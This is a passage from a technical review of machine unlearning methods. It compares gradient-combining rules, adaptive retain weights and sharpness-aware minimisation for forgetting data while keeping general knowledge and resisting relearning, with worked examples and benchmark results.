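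They also tested simultaneous ascent and descent in a baseline called NegGrad+. To balance forgetting and retention, they weighted the forget loss at 0.05 in small experiments and 0.0001 in large ones, and they warn that giving the retain loss too little weight quickly makes training explode. Chang and Khanna attribute their update rule to this work and describe SCRUB as simultaneous, but their formula matches NegGrad+, so their stability results do not directly cover SCRUB's alternating passes.

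### Measuring the swings

The most direct measurements on a language model come from Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*. They unlearned MUSE's news articles from Llama-2-7B with NPO and a retain loss, and tracked how well the combined step g served each objective:

A_f = g·g_f / ‖g_f‖² and A_r = g·g_r / ‖g_r‖²

A step raises the forget loss when A_f is negative and the retain loss when A_r is negative. With λ = 1, the step kept switching between favouring forgetting and favouring retention, and other fixed weights from 0.5 to 2 gave similar switching. The cosine between the forget and retain gradients was negative for most of the run, and training with gradient difference showed a similar conflict.

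This is good evidence of conflict but weaker evidence of oscillation. When gradients come from small batches, A_f and A_r can change sign from step to step just because one batch happens to contain harder examples than the next, while the losses on the full sets may still move smoothly. The run also partly succeeded despite the switching. In the comparison by Reisizadeh and colleagues, NPO eliminated word-for-word recall of the articles and kept 37.5 of the original 55.2 points of retained knowledge.

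In *CURE*, Chen, Amiri and colleagues (2026) made the same measurement on a Llama-2-7B model that predicts whether a user will like a film. The model was unlearning part of its training data with E2URec, an existing method for such recommenders. The step direction switched frequently early in training. The team also counted conflicting gradients, but they classed a conflict as severe once the cosine fell to −0.02, an angle of about 91 degrees. For two gradients of equal length and equal weight, a conflict at that threshold cancels only 2% of the progress on each loss. The size of the cosine and the ratio of the gradients' lengths matter more than how often the cosine is negative.

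*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, by Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), uses an explicit oscillation index. They unlearned 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 over 120 steps and measured the largest gap between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on any forget example. Once this gap reached a target of 0.22, they recorded how far it later rose above the target (the overshoot) and the sum of its absolute changes from step to step (the oscillation index). The baseline, Adaptive Gradient Unlearning, had an overshoot of 0.047 and an oscillation index of 0.189. Their version, which makes smaller updates in layers it classes as unstable, had an overshoot of 0.019 and an oscillation index of 0.118.

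The index counts all movement, so it does not isolate oscillation. A gap that fell steadily from 0.22 to 0.10 would score 0.12, the same as one that moved back and forth by 0.01 twelve times. The published trajectories show one reversal, in which the baseline's average divergence from the retrained model fell from 0.278 to 0.167 by step 60 and then rose to 0.198 by step 120. Both methods use gradients from the forget set only, so conflict with a retain gradient cannot explain the rebound. The reversal looks more like the rise and fall of forget quality on TOFU, where the model approaches the retrained model and then moves past it.

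Repeated swings in a language model's actual losses therefore remain poorly documented. A better test would measure the forgetting and retention losses on fixed sets of examples after every step and count the reversals, then repeat the run with a lower learning rate and with larger batches. A low enough learning rate should remove overshooting, and larger batches should reduce the noise. If forgetting still improved while retention worsened, and the opposite happened later, gradient conflict would be the likely cause.

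## Can the forget and retain gradients be reconciled?

With a fixed retain weight λ, the gradient with the larger norm dominates the step, and the norms change during training. Several methods therefore compute the forget gradient g_f and the retain gradient g_r separately, then combine them into a single direction g using a rule that depends on both. The update is still w ← w − ηg.

### Three rules for combining the gradients

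The simplest rule makes the two gradients equally long. Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, call it NGDiff, for normalised gradient difference:

g = g_f/‖g_f‖ + g_r/‖g_r‖

(They write it as a subtraction because they use the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, which points the opposite way.) The result bisects the angle between the two gradients, so a small enough step lowers both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposed.

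PCGrad, which comes from research on training one model for several tasks, changes nothing unless the gradients conflict. If they do, it removes the part of g_f that lies along g_r:

g = g_r + g_f − (g_f·g_r/‖g_r‖²) g_r

What is left of g_f is perpendicular to g_r, so to first order it neither helps nor harms retention. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, apply this projection separately to each module of the network. They also propose SAGO, which decides weight by weight:

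g_i = g_{f,i} if g_{f,i} and g_{r,i} do not have opposite signs, and g_i = g_{r,i} if they do

No component of a SAGO step opposes retention.

The table applies each rule to g_f = (−4, 3) and g_r = (0.8, 0.6). Their lengths are 5 and 1, and the angle between them is about 106 degrees.

| Rule | Step direction g | Change in L_f | Change in L_r | Cosine with g_f | Cosine with g_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
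| Plain sum | (−3.2, 3.6) | −23.6η | +0.4η | 0.98 | −0.08 |
| NGDiff | (0, 1.2) | −3.6η | −0.7η | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| PCGrad | (−2.08, 4.44) | −21.6η | −1.0η | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| SAGO | (0.8, 3) | −5.8η | −2.4η | 0.37 | 0.79 |

The plain sum of the two gradients mostly follows the forget gradient and raises the retain loss. PCGrad forgets about 8% less than the plain sum but lowers the retain loss. SAGO improves retention the most but achieves only a quarter of the plain sum's forgetting. Because the steps differ in length, the cosines are a fairer comparison.

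NGDiff and PCGrad both amount to an ordinary weighted loss with a retain weight that the method recalculates at every step. In this example, PCGrad's step equals g_f + 2.4g_r, and NGDiff's is parallel to g_f + 5g_r. Reshaping gradients by applying PCGrad to a whole network is therefore the same as rebalancing losses, although Xiao and colleagues conclude that reshaping matters more. Applied module by module, PCGrad gives each module its own retain weight. SAGO is different because, in general, no single weight can produce its step.

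SAGO protects only retention. If g_f were (−4, 1), its step would be (0.8, 1), and the forget loss would rise by 2.2η. SAGO's step is also not always closer to the retain gradient than PCGrad's when both parts have equal weight, although Xiao and colleagues say it is. For g_r = (1, 10) and g_f = (−5, 0.4), the cosine with g_r is 0.46 for SAGO and 0.89 for PCGrad, because SAGO discards the retain gradient wherever the two gradients' signs agree.

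SAGO does have one practical advantage over PCGrad. Adam rescales each component of the gradient but doesn't change its sign, so, ignoring momentum, SAGO's guarantee still holds after the rescaling, while PCGrad's right angle between the gradients is generally lost.

### The least damage for a set amount of forgetting

None of these rules lets a developer choose how much each step should forget. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, turn that choice into a small optimisation problem. Their method, hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning (HAMU), looks for the step Δw that minimises the change in retain loss, g_r·Δw, under two conditions:

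−g_f·Δw ≥ Q and ‖Δw‖ ≤ R

The forget loss must fall by at least Q, and the step can be no longer than R. The solution depends on κ = −g_f·g_r, which the paper calls the hardness. It is positive when the gradients conflict. If κ is at most −Q‖g_r‖/R, a pure retention step already forgets enough, and HAMU takes it. Otherwise the best step is

Δw = −(Q/‖g_f‖²) g_f − √(R² − Q²/‖g_f‖²) u

where u is the unit vector along the part of g_r perpendicular to g_f. The first term achieves exactly the required forgetting, and the second spends the remaining length on retention.

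Take the gradients from the table and set R to 1, so that no step can lower the forget loss by more than 5. With Q = 3, HAMU moves in the same direction as NGDiff and the retain loss falls by 0.60. With Q = 4 it falls by 0.35. Above Q = 4.8, every permitted step raises it. In general, damage is unavoidable once

κ > ‖g_r‖ √(‖g_f‖² − Q²/R²)

and HAMU then stops. This is a stopping signal that doesn't require a retrained model. However, it shows only that further forgetting will harm retention, which may happen before or after the model has forgotten enough.

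Chen and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with forget sets of varying difficulty, made by mixing images from one class with images drawn at random from all classes. The hardness κ rose almost in proportion to the share of images drawn from all classes (a correlation of about 0.99). When that share was three quarters, only HAMU clearly improved one objective without harming the other. When the whole forget set was drawn from all classes, even HAMU damaged retention. Hardness also increased during a run, so a step that is harmless early on may do harm later.

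On TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, only HAMU and gradient difference improved both losses, and HAMU improved them more. All the methods used the same learning rate, which can easily favour one of them. HAMU's guarantee of forgetting also depends on steps small enough for the first-order approximation to hold. A variant that guarantees retention instead slightly missed its target, but lowering the learning rate fixed this.

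### A retain weight that adjusts itself

Developers may find it easier to set a limit on the retain loss than to choose a weight λ. In the earlier one-weight example with a constant forget slope, λ = 1 gives a balance at w = 0.2, where the retain loss is 0.2. To keep the retain loss to at most 0.05, a developer needs λ = 2, which gives a balance at w = 0.1. In a real model, developers don't know in advance which λ will keep the retain loss within the limit.

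The augmented Lagrangian finds it during training. For a limit c, the model minimises

L_f + λ(L_r − c) + (μ/2)(L_r − c)²

and after each step the weight changes to

λ ← λ + μ(L_r − c)

While the retain loss is above the limit, λ keeps rising, and the squared term immediately adds pressure to bring the loss down. *SAMBAR* (2026), which uses the technique to teach robot models new tasks, compares λ to a price that rises until the constraint holds. A fixed penalty only produces a compromise between the two objectives. The gradient of the full expression is g_f + [λ + μ(L_r − c)]g_r, so this method also chooses the retain weight, but bases it on the damage so far rather than the current angle between the gradients.

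In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) set c to the value of the retain loss before unlearning. They accept that a carefully tuned fixed weight could give a similar trade-off, but argue that the adaptive weight is less sensitive to its settings. *SAUL* (2026) puts the constraint on the forget loss instead, so forgetting switches off once that loss reaches its target.

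### Results on language models

Xiao and colleagues tested PCGrad and SAGO on WMDP with the chat model Zephyr-7B. They first matched the amount of forgetting across methods as closely as they could, then compared accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell below gives biosecurity accuracy, then MMLU accuracy. The original model scored 64.4% on biosecurity and 59.8% on MMLU, and guessing gives about 25% on both.

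| Forget loss | Plain sum | PCGrad | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.5 / 53.0 | 26.0 / 54.1 |
| NPO | 30.5 / 38.2 | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.0 / 56.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 / 26.7 | 28.7 / 56.4 | 28.2 / 57.4 |

With the plain sum, two of the three models lost nearly all their general knowledge. PCGrad prevented most of that loss, and SAGO added only about one point. The gains were smaller in cybersecurity, where the plain sum did less damage. With gradient ascent, MMLU accuracy there was 55.6% for the plain sum, 58.5% for PCGrad and 59.7% for SAGO.

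The team also averaged the cosines between gradients over 100 steps of the cybersecurity run.

| Rule | g_f with g_r | Step with g_f | Step with g_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PCGrad | −0.52 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| SAGO | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

SAGO's steps aligned best with retention and worst with forgetting, as in the two-dimensional example. More surprisingly, the forget and retain gradients conflicted more with PCGrad than with the plain sum (first column), so PCGrad seems to prevent the conflict from causing damage without removing the conflict itself.

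Jin and colleagues tested NGDiff on TOFU's 10% split, measuring how much of the reference answer each model reproduced. On Llama-2-7B, NGDiff reduced this overlap from 1.00 to 0.002 for forgotten answers and left it at 0.724 for retained ones. Equally weighted gradient difference was nearly as effective at forgetting (0.011), but overlap on retained answers fell to 0.324. The benefit varied by model. With NGDiff, overlap on retained answers was 0.996 on Mistral-7B but only 0.428 on Falcon-1B, where dividing each loss by its own size gave 0.521 and forgot almost as much.

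On MUSE's news articles, NGDiff cut Llama-2-7B's word-for-word recall from 0.561 to 0.036. The model's score on knowledge it was meant to retain fell from 0.646 to 0.556, compared with 0.275 under gradient difference. However, NGDiff lowered the score on knowledge of the articles to be forgotten only from 0.755 to 0.455, while gradient difference lowered it to 0.287. Some of NGDiff's advantage in retention therefore came with less forgetting.

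The choice of forget loss also affects how much the forget and retain gradients conflict. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measure this with the G-effect, the dot product between the gradient of an unlearning objective and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on a given dataset. The G-effect should be strongly negative on the forget set and zero or higher on the retain set, where it equals g_f·g_r.

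They tracked both values on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the forget-set value fell from about zero to −350,000, and the retain-set value also fell. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. The values later returned towards zero, which means the damage had slowed, not that the model had recovered. NPO gave values far smaller in magnitude, but without a retain term its effect on the retain set remained negative overall for the objectives tested. Adding a retain loss to NPO helped, and a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions helped more.

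The G-effect depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their angle, so its huge values under gradient ascent partly reflect exploding gradients. Wang and colleagues therefore weighted each token's ascent by a power of its current probability, so the update fades as the token becomes unlikely. With a penalty for changing predictions on retained data, the weighted version kept utility at 0.51 on Phi-1.5 and 0.64 on Llama-2-7B, while plain gradient ascent reduced it to zero on both. Forget quality was 0.27 on Phi-1.5 but only about 10⁻⁷ on Llama-2-7B, so better retention gradients did not ensure that the model resembled a retrained one.

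### Damage near the forget set

A retain gradient averages over many examples, most of which may have little to do with the forget set. Cheng and colleagues measured the effects on related and unrelated examples separately by making an image classifier forget aquarium fish but not four other kinds of fish. One of their baselines, GDR, adjusts the direction and size of the updates to reduce gradient conflict. It lowered test accuracy from 90% to 9% on aquarium fish, from 80% to 22% on the other fish, and from 85% to 80% on unrelated images. GDR did far less damage to related examples in a test on offensive text, so the outcome depends on the data.

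Cheng and colleagues then tried to repair accuracy on the related examples with gradient projection, holding the average forget loss constant. Accuracy on the forget set still rose, because the model relearned the forgotten images most like the retained ones while its loss on the rest increased, which kept the average unchanged. Penalising changes in the whole distribution of forget losses kept training accuracy on aquarium fish at 0%, compared with 19% without the penalty. The repaired model scored 78% on the other fish. Zero accuracy is a stricter aim than matching a retrained model, which would probably still recognise many aquarium fish as fish.

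Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* that retained data can't fully prevent this kind of damage, at least in one simple setting. They study logistic regression with at least as many weights as examples, where unlearning assigns random labels to the forget set and trains normally on all the retained data. In the limit, the unlearned model matches the retrained model on every retained example but can still differ from it on new inputs that resemble forgotten ones.

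Suppose the retained example is (1, 0) and the forgotten example is (0.6, 0.8). A retrained model with weights (2, 0) gives them logits of 2 and 1.2. Random labels pull the forgotten example's logit to 0, while training on the retained example keeps its logit at 2, so the unlearned weights become (2, −1.5). For a new input (0.8, 0.6), the retrained model gives a probability of 0.83 and the unlearned model gives 0.67. More training on the retained example can't close this gap, because both models already have the same loss on it.

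The proof concerns random labels, but the difficulty probably extends to the gradient rules above, since their only information about retention comes from the retain examples sampled. Xiao and colleagues' results on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about real people, are consistent with this. Their retain set contained articles about people other than the 50 to be forgotten. On questions about subjects closely related to the forgotten people, the model scored 85.1 before unlearning and 56.9 after unlearning with the best version of SAGO. SAGO still did better than PCGrad (53.5) and the plain sum (44.9) with the same forget loss.

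Dolgova and Stich measured the local damage on CIFAR-100 after removing half the images of couches. Gradient ascent left overall test accuracy at 69.6%, close to the retrained model's 72.1%. But accuracy was only 31.0% on test images of couches, against 49.6% for the retrained model, and 66.6% on the couch images kept for training, against 99.7%. They then trained a small classifier on retained images near the forget set and used its predictions as new targets for the forgotten images. This raised accuracy to 97.4% on the retained couches, but only to 43.0% on the test couches.

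### Does reconciliation reduce oscillation?

The evidence that projection improves the final trade-off is much stronger than the evidence that it makes training steadier. In the constant-slope example, projection can even cause oscillation. Each loss has a weight of one half, so the forget gradient is −1 and the retain gradient is 5w. Ordinary training with a learning rate of 0.3 overshoots at first but settles at w = 0.2. With PCGrad at the same learning rate, w goes from 0 to 0.3, −0.15, 0.375 and −0.19, and ends up alternating between about 0.4 and −0.2. When w is positive, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so PCGrad removes the forget gradient completely and the retention step overshoots. When w is negative, the gradients agree and their combined step overshoots the other way. This is an extreme case, because a real model has many more directions in which to forget, but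 it shows that training can still overshoot after the conflict is removed.

Controlling the step length addresses overshooting more directly. Every ten steps, Jin and colleagues measure the retain loss a little ahead of and behind the current weights, fit a parabola through the three values, and choose the learning rate that reaches its lowest point:

η* = g_r·g / (gᵀH_r g)

The scheduler sets the learning rate to half the value at which the quadratic approximation stops predicting a fall in the retain loss. On Phi-1.5, it raised NGDiff's overlap with retained answers from 0.61 to 0.75 and gave steadier loss curves than the fixed rates tested. It doesn't help every method, since with equally weighted gradient difference it reduced retention from 0.31 to 0.03. Even without the scheduler, NGDiff did much better than gradient difference, which suggests that its rule for combining the gradients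 improves the trade-off between forgetting and retention, while the scheduler accounts for much of the steadiness.

An adaptive penalty can also cause swings. Its weight λ rises until the retain loss is back within its limit, by which time λ may be too high, and the run then forgets too little until λ falls again. *BLADE* reports recurring swings of this kind in PDU, which raises and lowers λ at the same rate. BLADE lowers λ much more slowly than it raises it, and its runs typically settled after one spike. The slower fall may not be the only reason, because the two methods also use different forget losses and train different parameters.

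Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, try to reduce the conflict itself. They measure the forget loss after a small trial step on the retain loss, at w − αg_r. To first order,

L_f(w − αg_r) ≈ L_f(w) − α g_f·g_r

so minimising it also favours weights where the two gradients agree. In image classifiers, the cosine between the gradients did stay higher than in ordinary training. When the models forgot a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the average gap from retraining across four measures was 0.89 percentage points, compared with 1.62 for the next best method. At 50%, another method did better, with a gap of 2.18 against 2.62. Patel and Qiu tracked the angle between the gradients, which doesn't show how often the losses themselves reversed.

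## How does sharpness-aware minimisation work in unlearning?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) measures the forget loss after a small trial step in the direction that would undo the most forgetting. Patel and Qiu's method also uses a trial step, but takes it on the retain loss. Foret and colleagues designed SAM to help models perform better on new data. In unlearning, its main purpose is to stop forgotten knowledge from returning when someone later changes the weights.

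Suppose a model with one weight has two minima with the same loss, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 100. Moving the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second. Ordinary training does not favour either minimum, because it uses only the loss at the current weights. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, so with ρ = 0.1 it favours the flatter minimum even if the loss there is 0.4 higher.

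### The worst small change to the weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as an attack that adds a change δ to the unlearned weights. The defence is to minimise the forget loss after the worst change of limited length:

min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(w + δ) + λL_r(w) ]

The retain loss stays at the unperturbed weights. For L_f they mainly use NPO.

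Finding the worst δ exactly would require a separate optimisation at every step. For small changes, however, L_f(w + δ) is approximately L_f(w) + δ·g_f, and a δ of fixed length makes this largest when it points along the gradient:

δ* = ρ g_f/‖g_f‖

With NPO and a single forget example, δ* is a small step towards relearning that example. NPO's gradient is W∇log p, and dividing it by its own length cancels W, leaving the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would raise the answer's probability. The trial step δ* therefore keeps its full length even after NPO's gradient has become small.

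Substituting δ* into the forget loss gives

L_f(w + δ*) ≈ L_f(w) + ρ‖g_f‖

To first order, SAM adds a penalty, ρ‖g_f‖, to the forget loss, where g_f is the gradient of that loss. Differentiating the penalised loss gives g_f + ρHv, where v = g_f/‖g_f‖ and H is the Hessian of the forget loss. The vector Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, so the update depends on curvature through this term.

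The formula doesn't support Fan and colleagues' argument that convergence drives Hv towards zero. If the forget loss is the only term, the penalised loss stops changing where ρHv = −g_f, so the curvature term ρHv cancels the gradient g_f and needn't be zero. At an exact minimum of the forget loss, the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero whatever the curvature.

SAM behaves differently in the two valleys as soon as the weight is slightly off the bottom. In this example, the learning rate is 0.01, ρ is 0.1 and the weight starts at 0.01. In the valley with curvature 100, ordinary descent reaches the bottom in one step. SAM computes the gradient at 0.11 instead, which gives 11 and moves the weight to −0.10. The next step moves it to 0.10, and it keeps jumping between these two values. In the valley with curvature 1, SAM settles into swings of only about 0.0005 on either side of the bottom.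 SAM can't settle at the bottom of a steep valley, and in a model with many weights this helps the run leave it for a flatter region.

Unlearning with NPO often has no minimum to settle in, because the loss keeps falling as the answer becomes less likely. In the earlier two-answer example, raising the logit difference z undoes the forgetting, so SAM computes the NPO gradient at z + ρ. Once p has fallen to 0.08, with β = 1 and a learning rate of 1, the next step lowers z by 0.14 under NPO alone and by 0.26 under SAM with ρ = 1. SAM therefore pushes the answer's probability further down and leaves a margin against later changes, much like the safety margin that the BLADE paper suggests adding.

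### One update, step by step

One update has five steps:

1. Draw a forget batch and compute its gradient g_f at the current weights w.
2. Compute the perturbation δ = ρ g_f/‖g_f‖.
3. Compute a new forget gradient g_f′ on the same batch, at the perturbed weights w + δ.
4. Draw a retain batch and compute its gradient g_r at the original weights w.
5. Update the original weights with w ← w − η(g_f′ + λg_r).

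The perturbation is temporary and affects the final update only through g_f′, the gradient measured at the perturbed weights. This avoids computing the Hessian, because g_f′ equals g_f + ρHv to first order. The procedure ignores that δ depends on w, but this changes the gradient only by an amount proportional to ρ².

Each update of NPO with SAM needs three gradient computations, while NPO with a retain loss needs two. If the batches are the same size, each update should take about 50% longer. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, measured 11.1 seconds per step for NPO with SAM and 7.7 seconds for NPO with a retain loss, an increase of 43%.

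### Four related methods

Fan and colleagues also tested four other ways to make the forget loss smoother around the final weights.

Randomised smoothing replaces the worst perturbation with random ones. It minimises the average of L_f(w + δ), where each component of δ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². To second order, this adds ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions to the loss, whereas SAM depends on curvature along the forget gradient. The experiments used three random perturbations to estimate the average.

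The gradient penalty minimises L_f + ρ‖g_f‖ directly. This is SAM's first-order approximation written as an explicit loss, so differentiating it involves the Hessian.

Curvature regularisation penalises the change in the gradient over a short distance μ:

L_f(w) + γ‖∇L_f(w + μv) − ∇L_f(w)‖

For small μ, the penalty is about γμ‖Hv‖. Unlike SAM and the gradient penalty, it doesn't penalise a steep slope that stays constant.

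Weight averaging leaves the loss alone and averages checkpoints from the run. If w_avg is already the average of n checkpoints, the next checkpoint w changes it to

w_avg ← (n w_avg + w)/(n + 1)

The WMDP runs lasted 125 steps, with the weights averaged every five steps from step 100. Averaging requires storing a second copy of the weights but no additional gradient computations.

### Results on WMDP

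Fan and colleagues unlearned biosecurity texts from Zephyr-7B and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They measured unlearning effectiveness as one minus accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The original model scores about 0.36 and random guessing scores 0.75. The table gives effectiveness before and after relearning on forget-set examples, with one pass unless more are specified. It also gives accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU before relearning.

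| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 2 passes | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Curvature regularisation | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
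| Gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

SAM slowed relearning considerably but didn't stop it. With the original model's 0.36 as the baseline, NPO with SAM preserved about nine-tenths of the forgetting after relearning on 20 examples, while plain NPO preserved just over half. After 60 examples, NPO with SAM preserved only about a quarter and plain NPO almost none.

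New examples did more damage than repeated ones. With SAM, effectiveness was 0.45 after one pass over 60 examples and 0.59 after three passes over 20, although both train on 60 examples in total.

SAM gave the best result in every relearning test, though it tied with randomised smoothing at 40 examples. Weight averaging nearly matched it on the mildest test with much less computation, but lost most of its advantage over NPO after three passes. The results are averages over five random draws of relearning examples and don't measure variation between unlearning runs, so small differences between smoothing methods may mean little.

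SAM also did better than the gradient penalty, although the two objectives are the same to first order. This is possibly because the searches covered very different strengths, with SAM's radius ρ ranging from 0.001 to 0.1 and the gradient penalty's coefficient from 1 to 10. The experiment doesn't show how the two methods would compare at equal strength.

NPO and SAM may have forgotten to different degrees even though both have an effectiveness of 0.74. Both models are almost at the level of guessing, so accuracy can't fall much further even if the right answers become less likely. In the two-answer example, SAM resists recovery because it has lowered the answer's probability further. Comparing the models' prediction losses on the forget set before relearning would help to separate this effect from that of greater flatness.

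The fall in MMLU from 0.44 to 0.42 is small compared with the loss from unlearning itself, since the original model scores almost 0.60. SAM did not recover that loss in this experiment.

### Other forget losses and datasets

In some tests, SAM helped gradient difference even more than it helped NPO. Measured after relearning with three passes over 20 examples, gradient difference's effectiveness was 0.53 with SAM and 0.36 without it. SAM also raised its MMLU score before relearning from 0.43 to 0.46. RMU's effectiveness rose only from 0.36 to 0.41 with SAM, possibly because RMU updates just three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change them all. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 instead of only layers 5 to 7 gave more protection, which supports this explanation.

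Models unlearned with SAM also recovered less of the forgotten knowledge than those unlearned with plain NPO when Fan and colleagues fine-tuned them on 60 examples of unrelated news, mathematics problems or film reviews. This test is useful because a developer may fine-tune an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose without knowing what it was made to forget. Fan and colleagues also found that smoothing helped against adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out forgotten knowledge without changing the weights.

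The benefits were smaller on MUSE. For the news articles, relearning raised NPO's word-for-word recall from 0 to 56.6 without SAM and to 51.5 with it, compared with the original model's 58.3. For the Harry Potter books, recall rose to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it, compared with the original model's 99.6. SAM slightly improved knowledge of the retain set in both cases.

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same step to models that describe images. Its forget set consists of phrases about objects that aren't in the picture, and its forget loss is gradient ascent on those phrases. The method perturbs only this loss and trains normally on accurate phrases and complete answers. The comparison method, EFUF, uses the same kinds of training data without SAM.

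The original LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned a non-existent object in 49.4% of its captions. EFUF reduced this to 41.8%, but relearning on 140 examples raised it to 48.9%. With SAM, the rate was 34.4% before relearning and 34.6% afterwards. In mPLUG-Owl-7B, SAM limited the effect of relearning but did not prevent it. The rate rose from 37.3% to 45.8% with SAM, compared with 43.6% to 59.1% with EFUF. In both models, the rate before relearning was lower with SAM than with EFUF, so SAM improved the initial forgetting as well as its persistence.

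### How large should the radius be?

Fan and colleagues tested three values of the radius ρ on the Harry Potter books. All three reduced word-for-word recall and forget-set knowledge to zero before relearning. The table shows how much of each returned afterwards.

| Radius | Retained knowledge before relearning | Word-for-word recall after | Forget-set knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAM | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
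| 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

The smallest radius had little effect. The largest protected best against word-for-word recall, but the model lost about a third of the knowledge it was meant to retain. The paper describes a radius of 0.1 as interfering with forgetting, but forgetting was complete and the measured loss was in retention. The radius chosen in the paper was 0.01.

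A radius ρ of 0.01 is tiny for a model with 7 billion weights. Because ρ limits the length of the whole perturbation, spreading it evenly would change each weight by only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. One Adam step with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can move a weight more than 80 times as far, so relearning takes the model well outside the region that SAM checks. The measured protection must extend beyond that region, or come from something other than the worst-case guarantee that motivates the method.

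### Testing several nearby points

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sharp Minima*, use several kinds of perturbation instead of one. Their method, StableUN, first takes a temporary forgetting step to weights w′. It then randomly chooses two perturbations from a pool of four:

- SAM's step of fixed length along the forget gradient
- a step proportional to the gradient
- random noise
- an average of the last five checkpoints

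The average forget loss at the two resulting points becomes a feedback signal, F. A second signal, R, is the retain loss at w′, estimated from five batches. StableUN combines them with the original forget loss into two gradients:

g₁ = ∇(½L_f + ½F) and g₂ = ∇(½L_f + ½R)

StableUN then combines the two with PCGrad, which here adjusts g₁ and leaves g₂ unchanged.

Across five forget losses, StableUN improved resistance to relearning by an average of 14.6 percentage points on WMDP's biosecurity questions and 10.1 on its cybersecurity questions. With NPO on the Harry Potter books, it lowered word-for-word recall after relearning from 43.8 to 15.2 and forget-set knowledge from 39.6 to 18.4, while retained knowledge rose from 34.2 to 36.8. On the news articles, recall after relearning fell from 46.7 to 21.5, but forget-set knowledge stayed at about 50.

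StableUN did not prevent plain gradient ascent from collapsing. On MUSE, the combination scored 0.0 for retained knowledge on the news articles and 1.8 on the books. StableUN improved the relearning scores in these cases, but the models were already useless.

The ablation on WMDP's cybersecurity questions shows why evaluations have to measure retention as well as recovery. Recovery here is the percentage-point rise in forget-set accuracy after relearning on 40 examples.

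| Base method | Feedback | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Recovery | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | None | 30.1 | 9.9 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent | Forgetting only | 23.9 | 0.2 | 25.5 |
| Gradient ascent | Retention only | 26.6 | 10.5 | 43.4 |
| Gradient ascent | Both | 24.4 | 0.1 | 36.6 |
| NPO | None | 34.9 | 5.0 | 46.8 |
| NPO | Forgetting only | 30.1 | 0.5 | 28.6 |
| NPO | Retention only | 35.0 | 4.9 | 46.6 |
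| NPO | Both | 32.9 | 1.2 | 45.4 |

Gradient ascent with forgetting feedback alone reduced the model's MMLU accuracy to about chance. Such a model may fail to relearn the forgotten material because 40 examples aren't enough to repair it. The result for the complete method with NPO is more convincing, since recovery fell by three-quarters while MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

It is less clear that the perturbations caused this improvement. Wu and colleagues set the radius of the SAM step to 0.0000001, which is 100,000 times smaller than the radius Fan and colleagues used. The two aren't directly comparable, because StableUN trains rank-8 adapters, but a perturbation this small would hardly change the gradient unless the curvature were enormous. The feedback also increases the total weight on forgetting from 1 to 1.5. A useful control would be ordinary NPO with that extra weight and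 no perturbations.

### PRISM: smoothing activations as well as weights

PRISM (Yan et al., ICLR 2026) adds a second form of smoothing, in the model's internal activations. It first trains a probe, a small classifier that uses one layer's activations to separate harmless text from text the model should forget. The probe also trains on activations shifted in the direction that most increases its error, with every component moving by the same small amount ε. This makes its decisions less sensitive to small changes in the activations.

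During unlearning, the probe stays fixed, and the forget loss becomes

L_f = L_NPO − κ log q(harmless)

where q is the probe's probability and κ is a weight. The second term moves forget-set activations towards the region that the probe classifies as harmless. PRISM then computes the SAM gradient of the combined loss and removes the part that lies along the retain gradient. PCGrad does this only when the gradients conflict, while PRISM does it at every step. The retain gradient still enters the final update separately.

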